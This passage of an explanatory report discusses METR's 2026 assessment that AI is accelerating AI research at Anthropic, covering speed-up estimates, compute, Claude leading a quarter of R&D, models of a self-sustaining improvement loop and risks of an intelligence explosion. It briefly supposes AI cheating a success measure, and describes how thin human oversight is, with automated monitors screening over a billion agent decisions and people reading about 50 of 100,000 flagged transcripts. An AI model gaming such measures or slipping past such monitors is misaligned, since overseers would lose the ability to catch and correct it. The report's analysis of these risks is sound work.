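After the report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may merely have gotten the same benefit a year later. This would also help explain the figure of 1.4, because an industry-wide comparison already includes OpenAI's faster progress in the earlier period.

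A new training method would make the line steeper once, whereas a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving the research that improves AI should make it steeper and steeper. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break, but a year of noisy data is too little to rule out a curve.

There may also have been a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who replotted METR's graph found that the points fit a sudden rise when Anthropic introduced its largest models, the Mythos family, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against the idea that there was a jump but no change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be read as showing one step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but the newer internal models make that reading hard to defend.

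### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

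METR examined Anthropic's training-compute data and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. A company can improve its models by training them on more chips, but Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could have made the line on the graph steeper only by growing faster than before.

That conclusion is about the computing power that goes into training models. Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), points out that researchers also use chips to test their ideas. He borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

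software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

For software to advance three times as fast, labor has to become 7.4 times as productive if research compute follows its old trend, but only three times as productive if the company triples its research compute. Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

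The difference between better software and extra chips matters for the future of the loop, even if one could still say that AI caused the purchase of the chips. Better software makes AI researchers more productive at once, whereas a company has to pay for chips and wait for manufacturers to make them. If research compute accounted for nearly half of the acceleration, progress could slow when the supply of chips did, and a government that wanted to slow the loop could limit the chips available for research, as Tadepalli suggests.

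### How much faster the researchers work

A company whose models improve twice as fast as before must have more than doubled its researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose training compute and better software used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to advance three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

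Software progress depends on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the required speed-up at roughly ten times, as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passed outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

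Cotra's figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal emoji polls on Slack, where they put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR rightly treats the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. Anthropic's researchers know the tools much better than those programmers did, but their impressions still add little support to the figure.

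In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had tried to estimate the speed-up from public data. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This makes research about 1.8 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. But AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. If it writes 1.8 times as much, the researchers' speed-up falls to about twofold. Researchers may also be using AI to write tools they would never have bothered to make by hand.

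Kwa's version of the calculation implies that research as a whole runs twice as fast if researchers work 3.5 times as fast. Cotra needs a factor of ten because she is explaining how fast the finished models improve, which also depends on training compute, and because she allows for ideas getting harder to find. A single multiplier for AI research is therefore ambiguous unless the source specifies what is speeding up.

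### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Its best-known finding is that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded it on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. No work reached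 AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

The index measures who does the work without accounting for its importance. If AI did 26 percent of tasks instantly and nothing else changed, research would run only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. A speed-up close to Cotra's would have to come mostly from the tasks that people and AI share. METR also reports that AI can't yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers saw "signs of life".

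The dates fit METR's view of the causes. The line on the graph became steeper in October 2025, several months before Claude led even 1 percent of the work. AI was already helping people write code by then, but the early part of the acceleration can't have come from research that Claude led.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports figures released by OpenAI on the tenth of its researchers who used coding agents most. Each went from using about $1,000 of agents a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. At the later rate, 250 working days would cost more than $1.7 million a person. Spending this much suggests that OpenAI considers the tools useful. But the figures cover only the cost of an input for the most enthusiastic users, and don't directly show how much better OpenAI's models were or how much sooner they arrived.

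### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In late September, before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that no explosion was in sight. He calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expected AI to keep advancing very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he thought that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and asked for better data.

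METR's report provides some, and a simple model, not Naam's own, shows how much difference it makes. Suppose each unit of progress makes AI better at research and so leads to *s* further units. One unit of progress made by people then grows to

1 + *s* + *s*² + … = 1/(1 − *s*)

units. The loop sustains itself if *s* reaches 1. If it is five to ten times too weak, *s* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI makes progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table works backwards from estimates of Anthropic's pace to *s*. In the row for a twofold pace with an 80 percent share, for example, AI contributes 80 percent of the extra speed. It therefore raises the pace to 1.8 times the old one, and *s* = 1 − 1/1.8.

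| Overall pace | AI's share of the extra speed | *s* | How much stronger the loop must become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 80% | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 0.24 | 4.1 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 0.33 | 3 times |
| 2 times | 80% | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's figure still holds at the bottom of METR's range, but at METR's central estimate, the strength the loop still lacks is less than half of what he thought. The model can't show that the loop already sustains itself, because any finite speed-up gives a value of *s* below 1. It also assumes that the present speed-up will last, but if ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of help from AI will produce less progress each year. Naam's point about ideas doesn't depend on whether there had been any acceleration by September, and METR's report doesn't refute it.

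Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the same month, agree that the loop was not yet strong enough but think it was probably getting close. The authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect *s* in the simple model to rise, because each generation of AI takes over more of the research, so each improvement speeds up more of the work. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. After full automation, a single company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If *r*, the returns to research, stayed at the 1.2 to 1.9 estimated for three subfields and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

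According to the paper, there is little evidence on whether a shortage of chips or the length of training runs would slow acceleration, and no data on which research tasks will take longest to automate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check this conclusion, the one they would most like to verify, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

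Cotra goes further than Chan and colleagues, writing that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it starts from a speed-up figure that could be 1.3 or 3 and assumes that none of the bottlenecks will limit progress.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He changed his mind in the autumn, and by November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030.

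Progress in mathematics moved Patel most. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that AI still shows little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that its absence should matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a new concept may be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know which training recipe works better, even if nobody can explain why. Patient searching and combining known ideas, which AI does very well, would therefore be worth more to them than to mathematicians.

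Patel, drawing on the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, gives the transformer as an example. He says most of the ideas behind it were already in circulation, and somebody could have invented it two years earlier. If many such combinations remain to be found, AI doesn't need great originality to find them. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an important "secret" might remain undiscovered, which would make progress come in jumps. Thousands of AIs trying combinations would find such secrets sooner, but might find many of them close together.

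In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers critics, including Cindy Wu, who had objected that a company must first define a measure of success that AI can't cheat, and that this is most of the work. Patel suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which developers already use to judge the main stage of training. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that improvements tend to spread beyond the test that first revealed them. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

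Wu also said that Patel took the automation of data work for granted. Patel and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better model designs did. But most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which ordinary machine-learning researchers work on.

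Patel's candidates make it more believable that AI can measure its own progress, but checking takes far more resources than in mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. A new training method may need a test at nearly full scale, which can take months and a large share of the company's chips. The comparison with mathematics therefore works best for ideas that researchers can test on a small scale. The same uncertainty about scale divides Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

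Patel's argument also assumes that AI will master AI research first and then use it to acquire other skills. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. When another critic told him that AI wasn't nearly so useful in a real job, he largely agreed. He said AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't be his video editor. If he is right, AI could remain disappointing at office work until shortly before it becomes better than people at everything.

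### Checkable work and research judgement

METR's November 20 update to its time-horizon tests fits the view that AI is advancing fastest where somebody can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. The tests cover only public models, so they understate what the leading companies' unreleased models can do.

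In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America suggests that the way developers train models may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

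Chan and colleagues cite mixed results on AI's ability to do research. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But in some situations, AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

A doubling in the growth rate of AECI at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that research ability is growing twice as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers the link between its own benchmark figures and broader ability uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its best models.

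Patel can accept all this and still expect rapid progress if AI research needs little judgement or people can supply it. A few experts might choose the questions while AI runs the experiments. But as AI gets faster at everything else, their choices take up a larger share of the total time, as in Gwern's formula for human supervision. AI's weak judgement matters most for full automation, where AI has to recognise by itself which results are worth following up.

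### Gradual inside the company, sudden outside it

The acceleration began while AI was still a flawed research assistant, as Christiano had predicted in 2018 when he argued that AI mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it. Anthropic's own statements also describe a gradual increase. In April 2026 the company described its acceleration as "well short of" a doubling due to AI. In August it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In its filing to go public, the company then warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling plausibly due to AI. Cotra interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

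In an earlier safety case, its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophe from AI automating research was very unlikely with the models it then had. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but objected that the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. This omission made the report more reassuring. Someone who watches only for an AI that can do all the research may feel safe while AI that does some of it is already shortening the time left to prepare.

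People outside Anthropic learned about the acceleration late. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public read this on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, which at twice the old pace is enough time for more than seven months of progress.

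The pace surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, as he thinks the companies had been saying as much. He puts Anthropic several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule.

Gradual progress gives people at Anthropic more chances to notice and correct faults, but they can inspect only a small part of what its AI does. IT之家 reports that the company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and a person sees about 50 of them. AI does nearly all of the checking, so its reliability matters as much as the time available to find faults.

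People also have to respond to warnings. On September 12, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). When METR left at the end of October, it found that Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as before.

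How much outsiders can do in the time available depends on the danger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that in computer security both attack and defence can move at the speed of AI, but this isn't true of disease. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. A model that can design viruses might also arrive before good safeguards against its misuse. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports from AI companies on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and how spending is split between people and chips. At present the companies decide which of these figures to publish, and when.
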